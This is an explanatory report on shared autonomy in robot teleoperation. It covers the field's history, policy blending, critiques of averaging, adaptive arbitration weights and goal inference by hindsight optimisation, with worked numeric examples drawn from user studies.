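# Shared autonomy: combining a machine's control with a human operator's, and learning from the operator's corrections

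## What shared autonomy is and where it came from

Shared autonomy is a way of controlling a device, such as a robot or vehicle, in which a human operator's input and the machine's own policy jointly determine what the device does. A policy is a rule that maps the current situation to an action. The operator may sit in the vehicle, wear the device or control it from far away. For example, a driver shares control with a lane-keeping system that turns the steering wheel, and a surgeon shares control with a robotic instrument that resists movement away from a planned cut.

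Many engineers say "shared control" instead of "shared autonomy", and attempts to distinguish the two terms have not produced agreement. In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021) proposed "shared control" for systems in which a person sets the machine's level of autonomy, and "shared autonomy" for those in which the machine adjusts it. In the survey *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025) went back to using the terms interchangeably because the ideas and the practice overlap so much. This report also treats them as synonyms.

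The arrangements related to shared autonomy are easier to tell apart. In direct teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's motion with no automated help. Thomas Sheridan defined it in 1992 as "direct and continuous control" (quoted in Goodrich, 2013). A fully autonomous robot does the task with no human input. In supervisory control, which *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places near full autonomy, the operator gives a goal, such as "fetch the cup", and the robot works out the movements. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns.

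*Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* compares several of these forms of control on one task: keeping a camera on the end of a robot arm lined up with a target that may be moving. Under manual control, a person watches a monitor and corrects the errors with a joystick. Under autonomous control, the tracking software does everything. Under shared control, both act at the same time, each on different directions of movement. Under traded control, one can hand the task to the other.

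Real systems fit these definitions less neatly. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested an arm that the user drives close to an object with a joystick. The user then taps a circle on a touchscreen, and the software carries out the fine movement. The researchers call this shared control, although by the definitions above it is mostly traded control.

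### Six directions of movement and a joystick with two

A machine's help is useful with an assistive robot arm because a joystick can't control all of the hand's movements at once. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people use a Kinova Mico, a commercially available arm for disabled users, to bring a fork directly above one of three bites of food. The hand has six degrees of freedom, meaning six independent ways to move: three directions and three rotations. The joystick has only two axes, so the six are split into three modes of two, and the user presses a button to change modes. Typically, one mode moves the hand across the table, another controls its height and rolls the wrist, and the third tilts and turns the wrist.

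An operator who wants the marshmallow on the left of the plate must first use wrist movements to point the fork tip downward. The operator then has to switch control modes, move the fork across the table, and probably switch modes again to straighten the fork.

Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time people spend switching modes. Six able-bodied people used the Mico to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a jar. On average, they spent 17.4 percent of the task time changing modes, which the researchers measured as the time the joystick stood still before and after each change. A change took between one and a little over three seconds on average, depending on the modes involved. The switches did not get significantly faster with practice, over about half an hour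 and more than 100 changes per person. The joystick had three axes. A two-axis stick needs more modes for the same arm, so the share of time lost is probably higher.

Switching also changes what people choose to do. In a second experiment, Herlant and colleagues had 15 people steer a dot across a screen, one axis at a time, and some faced an obstacle with a diagonal tunnel through it. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when mode changes had no delay, but some went the long way round to avoid switching when the delay was one second. Similarly, three people who used a Kinova arm at home every day said that eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. They also found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in.

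Some movements are very hard to make this way. When Styler and colleagues asked 12 power wheelchair users to open a cabinet door by joystick alone, 39 percent of attempts succeeded within the five-minute limit. A door swings in an arc, so the hand has to move and turn at the same time, but the joystick controls those two motions in different modes. Several participants avoided the wrist mode, and the door bounced back. Rotating the hand is generally harder than moving it from place to place, as Selvaggio and colleagues also note.

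*Point and Go* (2025) still describes mode switching as the standard for wheelchair-mounted arms, whose users often have two or three input axes for as many as seven degrees of freedom. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), where the operator controls a four-legged assistance robot with a mouth-operated joystick, one mode change takes a few seconds. But some users like direct control even when it is slow. After trying both systems, six of Styler's participants preferred the assisted one, five preferred the plain joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick mentioned flexibility and a greater sense of control, and several enjoyed trying to beat the software.

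### The vocabulary, with a fork

Most of the theory uses a few terms, which the plate of food can illustrate. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what to do next, here mainly the position and angle of the fork relative to the food. The *goal* is the bite the operator wants, which the machine is not given. The operator and the machine each have a *policy*. The operator's policy maps the state and the goal to a push on the joystick, and the machine's maps the information it has, including that push, to a motion of the arm. In formulas, *u* stands for the operator's input and *a* for the machine's action.

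*Cost* is a penalty for each moment or action on the way to the goal. Javdani and colleagues used a simple cost that stays constant while the hand is far from its target and shrinks as it gets close. The *cost-to-go* is the total expected cost from the present state until the fork reaches the goal. It differs from one goal to another. If the fork is hovering over the marshmallow, the cost-to-go is low for the marshmallow and higher for a goal across the plate. A good action leads to a state with a low cost-to-go.

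The operator's goal is still unknown, so the machine assigns a probability to each goal the operator may have. These probabilities are its *belief*. With three bites and no information about which one the operator wants, each might start at one third. A push to the left raises the probabilities of the bites on the left and lowers those of the others.

### From hot cells to orbit

The field began with the need to handle radioactive material from a safe distance. In 1949 Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, filed a patent for a manipulator whose arm reproduced the movements of the operator's hand. Goertz's 1963 publication on manipulators is the earliest work on shared control teleoperation that Javdani and colleagues cite.

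Distance created a different problem. Signals to and from a spacecraft take time to arrive, so the operator sees the result of each movement late and cannot steer continuously. In 1967, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which the person sends goals and a routine on the remote machine uses feedback to carry them out. This helps even without a delay, because the machine can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

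According to the history in Hagenow and colleagues, which Sheridan reviewed, the term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s during work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Those first systems, meant for space station operations, observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the motion to fit it. At the time, engineers classed both shared control and traded control as forms of supervisory control. The laboratory continued to work on both. NASA JPL's *Shared and Traded Control for Remote Teleoperation* describes a later system that had two arms, each with eight degrees of freedom, and hand controllers that passed forces back to the operator. Operators used it for jobs such as selecting tools and cutting bundles of wire.

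Another line of work did not try to guess the operator's intentions. Oussama Khatib's artificial potential fields (1986) push a robot away from obstacles and pull it towards a goal. Louis Rosenberg's virtual fixtures (1993) are software barriers and guides that steer a remote hand roughly as a ruler steers a pencil. *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019) recounts that Rosenberg compared several designs on a remote peg-placing task using Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to the target's distance and size. Surgical robots still use such fixtures to keep an instrument on a planned path.

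The term "shared autonomy" entered robotics only in the early 1990s, with ROTEX, the Robot Technology Experiment of the German space agency DLR. Its robot had its own sensors and local feedback loops, so it could handle the contact in a job such as turning a shaft while people directed the work. Researchers around the project already used both terms for the same thing.

### How much evidence there is

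Hagenow and colleagues also searched two robotics journals and one large conference for papers from 2020 to 2024 that mention either term. They found 405 and kept the 195 that had built such a system. Assistive robots were the most common application, with 49 papers, followed by general manipulation (46), medical robots (35), ground navigation (20) and drones (11). Eight papers were on space, where the field first developed. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common input, used in 54 papers, while only four papers used language.

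The methods were more scattered. These are some of the 21 categories in the survey; one paper can fall under several.

| Method | What the machine does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Picks the motion that scores best on a stated objective, such as avoiding collisions while staying near the operator's command | 41 |
| Input blending | Combines the operator's command with its own, often as a weighted average | 32 |
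| Compliance control | Yields more or less stiffly when a person pushes | 24 |
| Intent or goal inference | Estimates what the operator is trying to do | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error from a reward signal | 20 |
| Filtering | Alters inputs that would make the motion unsafe or unstable | 18 |
| Virtual fixtures | Guides motion along set paths or blocks off regions | 14 |
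| Traded control | Takes turns with the operator | 12 |
| Imitation learning | Learns from human demonstrations | 11 |
| Large language models | Mostly interprets instructions or infers intent from language | 3 |

The counts leave out specialist journals and conferences, so they probably understate the work on surgery and cars.

According to the survey's text, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, which usually means there was no user study or only an informal demonstration by the researchers. The lowest bin of the survey's histogram contains 63 papers, and Hagenow and colleagues do not explain the difference. So between about a fifth and a third of the papers offer little or no evidence of how well other people can use the system. In the remaining studies, the median number of participants was 10.

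Whether 10 participants are enough depends on the question. Most such experiments have each person try every version, which removes much of the variation between people. Styler and colleagues calculated that they needed 12 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent saving in time, if the saving varied between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That figure matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would need about 15. On the same assumptions, 10 people are enough only if the saving is at least about 25 percent. Small studies can therefore show that an assisted arm is much faster, and some effects in this field are that large. They are poor at ranking two good methods, and a preference split of six to five is almost no evidence of which system most users would choose.

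These small studies provide even less evidence about rare failures. If ten people each complete five trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about one in seventeen trials, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Most experiments in the survey also lasted under an hour, too short to show how people's habits change once they live with a machine. The participants are often not the intended users. Javdani's 23 volunteers in the feeding study were able-bodied, as were Herlant's six. Measures and tasks differ so much between papers that researchers can rarely pool the results.

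### What a push on the joystick means

Much of the disagreement in shared autonomy is over how to interpret the operator's input. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a fork towards a marshmallow and the operator pushes the joystick to the right, where there is a piece of melon. Some methods treat the push as a command to average with the machine's own, as in the policy blending that Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised in 2013. Others treat it as evidence that the operator wants the melon. The machine then acts on its updated belief, for instance by hindsight optimisation, which chooses actions as if the true goal were about to become known. A safety engineer might treat the push as an order that the arm should follow exactly unless the fork is about to hit something. The push may also be a sign that the arm was wrong about what this person likes and should behave differently at the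 next meal too.

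## Averaging the operator's command with the machine's

The simplest way to turn two commands into one action is to take a weighted average. If the operator pushes the arm to the left and the software computes a motion to the right, the arm does something in between, and a weight determines how far it leans to either side. Engineers had been building systems like this for decades when Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, worked out what the systems had in common. They called the scheme policy blending. The robot carries out the action

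(1 − α)u + αa

where u is the operator's input, a is the machine's action and α is the arbitration weight. The weight is the machine's share of the blend, from 0 (operator alone) to 1 (machine alone), and it can change from moment to moment. If the operator commands 10 cm per second to the left and the machine 10 cm per second to the right, α = 0.3 gives 4 cm per second to the left.

At each step of the control loop, the software predicts which goal the operator wants, plans a motion towards it, sets α and executes the blend. When the prediction is right, blending multiplies the operator's error by 1 − α, so at α = 0.5 a command that is 4 cm per second off course ends up 2 cm per second off. When the prediction is wrong, the blend includes a fraction α of the machine's error.

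### Predicting the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa compared two ways to predict the goal. Nearest-goal prediction, which they call "amnesic", uses only the operator's current input and selects the closest object. Memory-based prediction also uses the path so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the path is proportional to the probability of the path given the goal times the goal's prior probability, P(G).

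That requires a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that operators roughly minimise some cost C, such as the length of the path, but do so imperfectly. The principle of maximum entropy turns this assumption into a probability that falls exponentially as the cost of a path rises. An exact calculation would have to add up every way of completing an unfinished path, which is too slow for an arm with many joints. They therefore approximated the sum around the cheapest path. For a quadratic cost, the result simplifies to

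score(G) = P(G) · exp(−[C(S→X) + C\*(X→G) − C\*(S→G)])

Here S is the starting point and X is the current position. C(S→X) is the cost of the path the operator actually took, and C\* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. The bracket is the extra cost of reaching the goal this way instead of by the best route from the start. The larger this extra cost, the less likely the operator wants that goal.

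Suppose a piece of melon lies 40 cm straight ahead of the fork, and a marshmallow lies 20 cm ahead and 15 cm to the left. The operator has moved the fork 20 cm straight ahead. The marshmallow is now 15 cm away and the melon 20 cm, so nearest-goal prediction picks the marshmallow. But going to the marshmallow this way takes 20 + 15 = 35 cm, which is 10 cm longer than the direct route, while the path to the melon has no detour. If both goals started out equally likely and each 10 cm of detour multiplies a goal's score by e⁻¹, the marshmallow's score is about 0.37 times the melon's, and the melon gets a probability of about 73 percent.

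Dragan and Srinivasa tested both predictors on movements recorded in their user study. The memory-based one identified the right object for much more of each movement, while nearest-goal prediction typically switched to the right object only at the very end. The comparison favoured the memory-based method because the target was always the farther of two objects. They estimated that a fairer mix of targets would raise nearest-goal prediction's success rate by almost 50 percentage points, which would still be lower than the memory-based method's.

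They also looked for failures by moving the other object around in the recorded scenes. If two goals lie in a line, both get the same score until the operator reaches the nearer one. A small wobble then counts more heavily against the nearer goal, so the predictor favours the farther one. In some other scenes it wrongly favoured the object on the right. These errors arise because people don't steer as the cost function assumes. Some participants moved one joint at a time, which makes the path longer but the task easier.

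Once the software has a goal, it plans a motion towards that goal. The planner can use a different cost function from the one used for prediction, because the interface alone may make the operator's path awkward. In the user study, the planner took the shortest path through the space of joint angles.

### Setting the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the machine's confidence in its prediction. Their simplest measure of confidence is

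c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. With D set to 50 cm, confidence is 0.2 at a distance of 40 cm and 0.8 at 10 cm. This is crude. A hand that passes close to the wrong object on its way to the right one produces high confidence in the wrong goal, particularly if the software predicts the goal by distance too. The probability of the predicted goal is an alternative measure.

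A second function turns c into α. Under "timid" assistance, α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the operator always keeps some control. Under "aggressive" assistance, the machine takes over completely as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

Many older methods fit the same formula with a particular choice of a and α:

| Method | Machine's action a | Weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | The motion that a repulsive force from the obstacles would produce | Constant |
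| Virtual fixture | The operator's command projected onto a set path | The stiffness of the fixture |
| Automatic takeover | A complete motion, such as finishing a grasp | Jumps from 0 to 1 at a trigger, such as a set distance from the object |
| Automatic control of one aspect | For example, the angle of a part during insertion | Always 1 for that aspect |

Suppose a virtual fixture follows a straight line, and the operator commands 4 cm per second along the line and 3 cm per second sideways. The projection keeps the motion along the line and removes the sideways motion. At α = 1 the hand can't leave the line. At α = 0.5 it drifts sideways at 1.5 cm per second, which an operator would feel as a soft guide.

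The formula covers so many methods partly because both a and α may depend on anything, including the operator's input. Almost any controller can therefore be written as a blend of some kind. Writing methods this way makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't show that averaging is a good idea.

Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that blending can create an inescapable local minimum, a position in which the arm stays still whatever the operator does, only if the machine cancels every possible input. For (1 − α)u + αa to equal zero for every input u, the machine's command must be a = −ku and its weight α = 1/(k + 1), for some k of zero or more. At α = 0.5, for instance, the machine's command would have to be the exact opposite of the operator's. If α is zero for even one push, that push moves the arm.

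The exception includes the case k = 0, in which the machine has full control and its action is to stay still. This is more plausible than a machine that opposes every push, because it is what an aggressive assistant does once it has arrived at the wrong object. The operator can still move the arm if some input changes the prediction or the confidence. Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only that some input will move the arm, possibly in a direction the operator doesn't want.

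### The 2012 user study

Dragan and Srinivasa tested timid and aggressive assistance with eight students. Each student steered a robot called HERB with the pose of their own arm, which a body-tracking sensor measured. The task was to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. That object was within comfortable reach in easy tasks and at the limit of the interface's reach in hard ones.

The researchers also controlled whether the machine's prediction was right. In the "right" trials, they told the software which object was the target. In the "wrong" trials, the software used nearest-goal prediction, so it headed for the wrong object until the participant's arm came closer to the right one. Every participant tried both kinds of assistance on all four combinations of difficulty and prediction.

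A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and trials with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one. Overall, trials with aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer than those with timid assistance, but the machine's prediction was wrong in half the trials. On hard tasks with a right prediction, aggressive assistance was faster for all eight participants, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred experiments.

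From these data, Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance is more efficient only if the machine is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. At that break-even point, a wrong prediction loses about five times as much time as a right one saves. Together with the 19.4 seconds, this implies that aggressive assistance saved roughly 9 seconds when the machine was right and lost roughly 48 when it was wrong. The threshold is uncertain because the study had only eight participants. It also depends on how hard a mistake is to undo, and the researchers had placed the objects so that participants could only just correct a wrong prediction.

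Participants mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's short account of the same study, reports that all participants favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the machine was right and clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. They were split on easy tasks when the machine predicted correctly. Some chose the timid mode, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without noticing that they had no control. After seeing the robot make a mistake, participants no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was heading for the right object.

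These results helped explain a contradiction in earlier work. Erkang You and Kris Hauser had found that people preferred a fully autonomous mode, while Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues had found that they preferred manual control. The first experiment used a difficult motion-planning problem on which autonomy saved a lot of time, whereas in the second the two modes took about equally long.

Mistakes by an aggressive assistant are at least easy to detect. Participants quickly moved against the robot when it set off towards the wrong object. The software calculated confidence from the participant's arm movements, so this resistance lowered the confidence and returned control to the participant.

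### Two safe paths that average to a collision

The user study varied whether the machine had the right goal. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, pointed out that the average of the operator's and the machine's paths can be unsafe even when they agree on the goal and each has a safe path to it.

Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle. Measured sideways from the robot's centre line, with left as negative, the obstacle extends from −0.5 to 0.5 m. The operator aims to pass it at −1 m and the machine at +1 m. The blended path passes at

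(1 − α)(−1) + α(1) = 2α − 1

which is inside the obstacle for every α from 0.25 to 0.75. With equal weights the robot drives into the middle of it. Below 0.25 the operator is steering almost alone, and above 0.75 the machine overrides a choice that was perfectly safe. The sum also treats the robot as a point. For a robot 0.4 m wide, the dangerous range grows to 0.15–0.85.

A real controller has some protection, because the planner can replan from the robot's current position. At α = 0.3 the robot first drifts to the left, and the planner may then switch to the left-hand route. Whether it switches in time depends on the robot's speed, the distance and how strongly the planner favours the right-hand route.

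The average of two safe commands is guaranteed to be safe only if the set of safe commands is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The set is not convex when an obstacle lies between two safe routes. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the same objection for cluttered scenes, but still counts linear blending among the most widely used methods.

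Trautman's alternative is to choose among combinations of whole paths. Let h be the path the operator intends, r the robot's path and e the movements of people and obstacles. The method assigns a joint probability to each combination:

p(h, r, e) ∝ ψ(h, r) · p(h) · p(r, e)

The factor p(h) predicts the operator's path from past inputs. The factor p(r, e) is high for robot paths that are safe and efficient given what everything else may do. The "agreeability" term ψ(h, r) = exp(−(h − r)²/2γ) shrinks as the robot's path departs from the operator's, and γ sets how much departure the method allows. The robot finds the most probable combination of h, r and e, then follows r.

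In the obstacle example, the planner keeps both routes as candidates. Suppose it gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and that for each route the tolerance γ and the spread add up to 0.5 m². The operator's path is 2 m from the right-hand route, so the agreeability term multiplies that route's weight by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The left-hand route keeps its weight of 0.4, which is now about 36 times that of the right-hand route. The robot passes on the left, as the operator wanted, and the machine can still help with the details of that route.

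Trautman showed that ordinary blending follows from this model under two restrictions. The operator's intended path must be exactly the current input u, and the machine's prediction must have a single peak, a bell curve around a with variance σ². The most probable path is then the weighted average (1 − α)u + αa, with

α = γ/(γ + σ²)

The machine's weight is large when the method tolerates departures from the operator's path or when only a narrow range of paths is good. If either prediction has several peaks, the blend is generally not the most probable combination, because it averages the highest peak of each prediction even though a lower peak of one may fit much better with the other. Blending remains optimal if the two highest peaks are close together.

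Another of Trautman's objections, that blending counts the same evidence twice, applies directly when the machine first predicts the operator's goal. The operator's push influences the machine's action through the predicted goal, then enters the average again as u. A designer can partly compensate by tuning α, but Trautman saw no statistically sound way to choose the correction.

These results are mathematical, and "suboptimal" means suboptimal under Trautman's own joint probability. The paper states that "no experiments were performed". The proof does not show how often averaging causes trouble in practice, whether a computer can find the best combination fast enough, or whether operators would like the result. The nearest evidence comes from robots with no operator. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes the version for autonomous navigation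 through crowds as about three times as safe and efficient as nearly all its rivals.

A guard that ignores unsafe commands from the operator, an obvious repair, can also reject useful ones. Trautman illustrated this with a thought experiment about a robot in a crowded hallway. The operator hears that a lift is coming, knows that the crowd is about to clear and directs the robot straight ahead. The guard rejects the command because people are still in the way, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. A method that still considers the unlikely route through the crowd could follow the operator's command. But it would need a good estimate of how likely the crowd is to move, because an overoptimistic estimate could lead it to choose a blocked route.

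Other critics object to the averaging itself. Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, point out that the two signals may differ in nature and meaning. They contrast blending, which combines the inputs in parallel, with methods that work in series, where the machine takes the operator's input into account and then issues the only command. Hindsight optimisation works this way, and Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, found it faster than blending, though users' ratings were mixed. Some commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a robot that accepts only "up" and "right", and proposes blending the probabilities of the commands instead, so that the robot sometimes goes up and sometimes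 right.

### Choosing the weight more carefully

Most of the replies keep the average and improve the weight, α. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the weight should depend on the machine's confidence in itself and in the operator, and on who the operator is. One way to allow for the operator is to ask them, as in a project described in Northwestern University's *Shared Control*, where people with and without spinal cord injuries gave spoken instructions to change how the system set the weight.

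*Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (Oh, 2024) describes a method that detects decision points, where the motions towards the possible goals diverge, and gives the operator more control there. Oh then used the same idea to train a weighting function by reinforcement learning. This addresses the case that worried Trautman, in which the prediction has several peaks. In the example above, a similar rule for routes around an obstacle would push α below 0.25 and let the operator go left. The robot would avoid the collision, but the operator would get little help until the choice was made.

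In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) trained a system, BRACE, that sets the weight from the machine's entire belief over goals, along with the state and nearby constraints such as obstacles. It learns to predict goals and set the weight together, so poor control also leads it to revise how it predicts. They report a success rate 6.3 percent higher than that of earlier learned assistants and paths that were 41 percent more efficient. They mistakenly describe Dragan and Srinivasa's weight as fixed, though it varied with confidence from the start. BRACE is new in using the whole belief and in training prediction and weighting jointly.

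Farhadi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, help should decrease as the goal becomes more uncertain and increase as constraints tighten. The claim about constraints is close to one of the assumptions, that assistance becomes more valuable as constraints tighten. The two rules can conflict, for example when the operator approaches an obstacle and hasn't yet revealed which way to go. Help should then decrease because the goal is uncertain, but increase because the obstacle tightens the constraints.

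A single weight α can only produce commands on the straight line between the operator's command and the machine's. If every useful command lies off that line, no value of α will produce one. Using a separate weight for each direction of movement allows any command in the box that has the two original commands at opposite corners.

Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, adopted separate weights for a different reason. With a single weight that rises near the goal, the machine takes over everything at once. An operator who first gets the hand into position and then turns it to grasp from the side will find that the machine has already taken control of the rotation. Bowman and Zhang set the weight for each direction i as

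αᵢ = Hᵢ + Bᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

The software computes Rᵢ from the robot's progress in that direction and Hᵢ from the progress of the operator's hand. It also uses changes in speed to estimate Bᵢ, which is how willing the operator is to accept help in that direction, from 0 to 1. If the robot is ahead and the operator seems unwilling, αᵢ falls back to Hᵢ.

Ten volunteers used hand movements to make a robot take kitchen utensils from a holder and drop them in a bin. Bowman and Zhang deliberately made the task hard, with a time delay, a single camera view and errors in the machine's estimate of the goal. Participants finished significantly faster with separate weights than with a single one, and the robot's motion was closer to their own. The success rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The method partly guarantees the closer match, because it gives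 control back to the operator where the operator and the machine disagree, so the gain in speed is better evidence that the extra control was useful.

### Blending without a weight

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) showed that the safe range for a fixed weight can depend heavily on where an obstacle is. In a simulation, the machine followed a path that would hit the obstacle, while a simulated operator pushed away whenever the robot came too close. The largest machine share that still avoided a collision was 0.1 with the obstacle in one place and 0.6 with it in another.

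Maeda's solution has no α. The machine's motion comes from a dynamical movement primitive, an equation that acts like a damped spring. It pulls the robot towards the goal along a preferred path and brings it back after a disturbance, which here is the operator's input. When the operator pushes the robot off course, the primitive continues from the new position, so the resulting path reflects both the operator's input and the machine's. When there are several possible goals, the system runs a primitive for each and follows the one that best matches where the robot's hand is pointing. In the simulation, the robot avoided the obstacle in both places with this method. The designer still has to choose the spring's stiffness, which has much the same effect as a weight.

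Eleven people then tried two versions on a simulated mobile robot. In the continuous version, the operator's input and the primitive act at the same time. In the alternating version, the primitive pauses while the operator steers and resumes afterwards, which is close to traded control. On a task with several possible targets, both versions cut the share of time people spent giving commands by more than 60 percent compared with direct teleoperation, and the task took no longer. Part of that reduction was built into the experiment, because the primitive drove the robot forward and Maeda had disabled the forward key.

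With moving obstacles, direct teleoperation took one or two seconds longer but led to slightly fewer collisions. Participants found the alternating version less tiring than direct teleoperation and equally easy to use. Their opinions of the continuous version varied widely. On the obstacle task, about as many gave it the worst score for ease of use as gave it the best.

### When the operator's command arrives late

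Over a network, the blend mixes a current command from the machine with an old one from the operator. If the operator's command takes time τ to arrive, the robot executes (1 − α)u(t − τ) + αa(t). The operator is also reacting to an outdated picture, so u is already out of date when it is sent.

*Enhancing Shared Autonomy in Teleoperation under Network Delay* (Gulecyuz, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight α for delay. The system learns the task gradually from the operator's demonstrations and sets α by balancing the delay's effect on the operator's confidence against its own confidence in what it has learned. It also accounts for the delay when interpreting the operator's input, since a person who sees the robot late will seem to be aiming at the wrong place. Delay can make the forces between the operator and the robot build up until the system becomes unstable, so a controller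 limits the energy in the loop. In tests with 12 participants, the method improved prediction of the operator's intent, task performance and the quality of the final learned behaviour.

In newer systems, the machine's command comes from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *TEAR* (2026) runs such a model on the robot and shifts authority between it and the operator according to the state of the network and the task. The weighting rules can still be simple. One mode in *SAPS* (2026) sets α to 0.5 whenever the person is steering and to 1 otherwise.

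A fixed weight can also help on a poor connection. Kokkinis, Hernandez Herranz and Zhang (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network*, had an operator steer a virtual spaceship over a working 5G test network. The assistant ran next to the game, on the far side of the network, so network delay did not affect its only inputs, the ship's velocity and the forces on the ship. Heavy traffic raised the median round-trip delay to 113 milliseconds, and the delay kept growing during the task. Assistance cut the average completion time by 20.6 percent under those conditions, and by at least 15.5 percent when the connection was better.

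Assisted steering on the congested network was faster than unassisted steering on a network that gave the operator's signals priority, where the median round trip was about 16 milliseconds. Only one operator was tested, so the difference between 15.5 and 20.6 percent may be due to chance. Because the weight α was the same in every condition, the experiment can't show whether it should rise with the delay.

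## Treating the input as evidence about a goal

A machine that blends its commands with the operator's usually has to pick one goal before it can help. By the time it can predict the goal reliably, the operator may already have completed most of the task. In 2015 Javdani and colleagues argued that the machine often doesn't need to pick, because some actions serve several goals. If there are three bites of food on a plate, the fork has to point downward and move towards the plate whichever bite the operator wants, so the arm can start both movements straight away.

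Kris Hauser had already built a system in 2013 that planned for every likely goal at once, but its calculation worked only if the cost was the squared distance to the goal. Javdani and colleagues allowed any cost function whose cost-to-go a computer can calculate. A longer paper, posted in 2017, added tests on feeding.

In this method, the operator's push still moves the arm directly. The machine also uses the push as evidence to update its belief about the goal, then adds its own movement to suit that belief.

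### A hidden goal

The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes how to act well when part of the state is hidden. Here the operator's goal, g, is hidden, and the machine can observe the rest of the state, x, such as the position of the hand. At each step the operator gives an input u, the machine observes it and chooses an action a, and both u and a move the arm. Every step has a cost, and the machine tries to minimise the total expected cost under its belief b(g).

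To learn from the input, the machine needs a model of how a person with each goal would steer. Javdani and colleagues used the same maximum-entropy model as Dragan and Srinivasa:

P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(−[Q(x, u, g) − V(x, g)])

V(x, g) is the cost-to-go for an operator who wants g and steers as well as possible from here. Q(x, u, g) is the total cost of making the input u first and steering as well as possible afterwards. The bracket is therefore the extra cost of that one input, and inputs with a high extra cost are improbable. Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities over all the inputs so far:

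b(g) ∝ P(g) · P(u₁ | x₁, g) · P(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right. Each is 44.7 cm away in a straight line, and both start out equally likely to be the goal. If the operator pushes the hand 1.5 cm to the right, the path to the right-hand cup becomes about 0.85 cm longer than the direct one, and the path to the left-hand cup about 2.2 cm longer. If each extra centimetre multiplies the probability by e⁻¹, the odds become about 80 to 20 in favour of the right-hand cup. A push straight ahead would have left the odds equal.

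Only the operator's inputs enter this product. Some earlier predictors used only the arm's starting and current positions, which works if the operator made the whole movement. With assistance, the machine makes part of the movement. Suppose the arm moves another 10 cm forward and 3 cm to the right under the machine's control. If the software attributed that movement to the operator, the probability it assigns to the right-hand cup would rise from 80 to about 99 percent, although the operator had done nothing more. The machine would then pull harder to the right, and the software would count the resulting movement as further evidence.

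### Acting as if the goal were about to become known

An exact solution to the POMDP would need a plan for every belief the machine might come to hold. That is too much to compute when positions and velocities vary continuously. Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimisation, or QMDP, which assumes that the machine will learn the true goal at the next step. The machine can then treat each goal separately, and it picks the action a that minimises

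Σ b(g) · Q(x, u, a, g)

The Q-value in this sum is the cost of taking action a now, after input u, plus the cost-to-go from the resulting state if the goal is g. The sum weights each goal's Q-value by the goal's probability.

Hindsight optimisation assumes a separate best plan for each goal and averages their costs. This average is a lower bound on the true expected cost, because in reality a single plan has to serve every goal until the operator reveals which one is right. With distance as the cost, the estimate for the two cups is 44.7 cm. An arm moving on its own could not achieve that average without knowing the goal, because the direct paths to the cups diverge from the start. If it moves straight ahead for 20 cm and the goal then becomes clear, its whole path is 48.3 cm long, so moving early adds only 3.6 cm.

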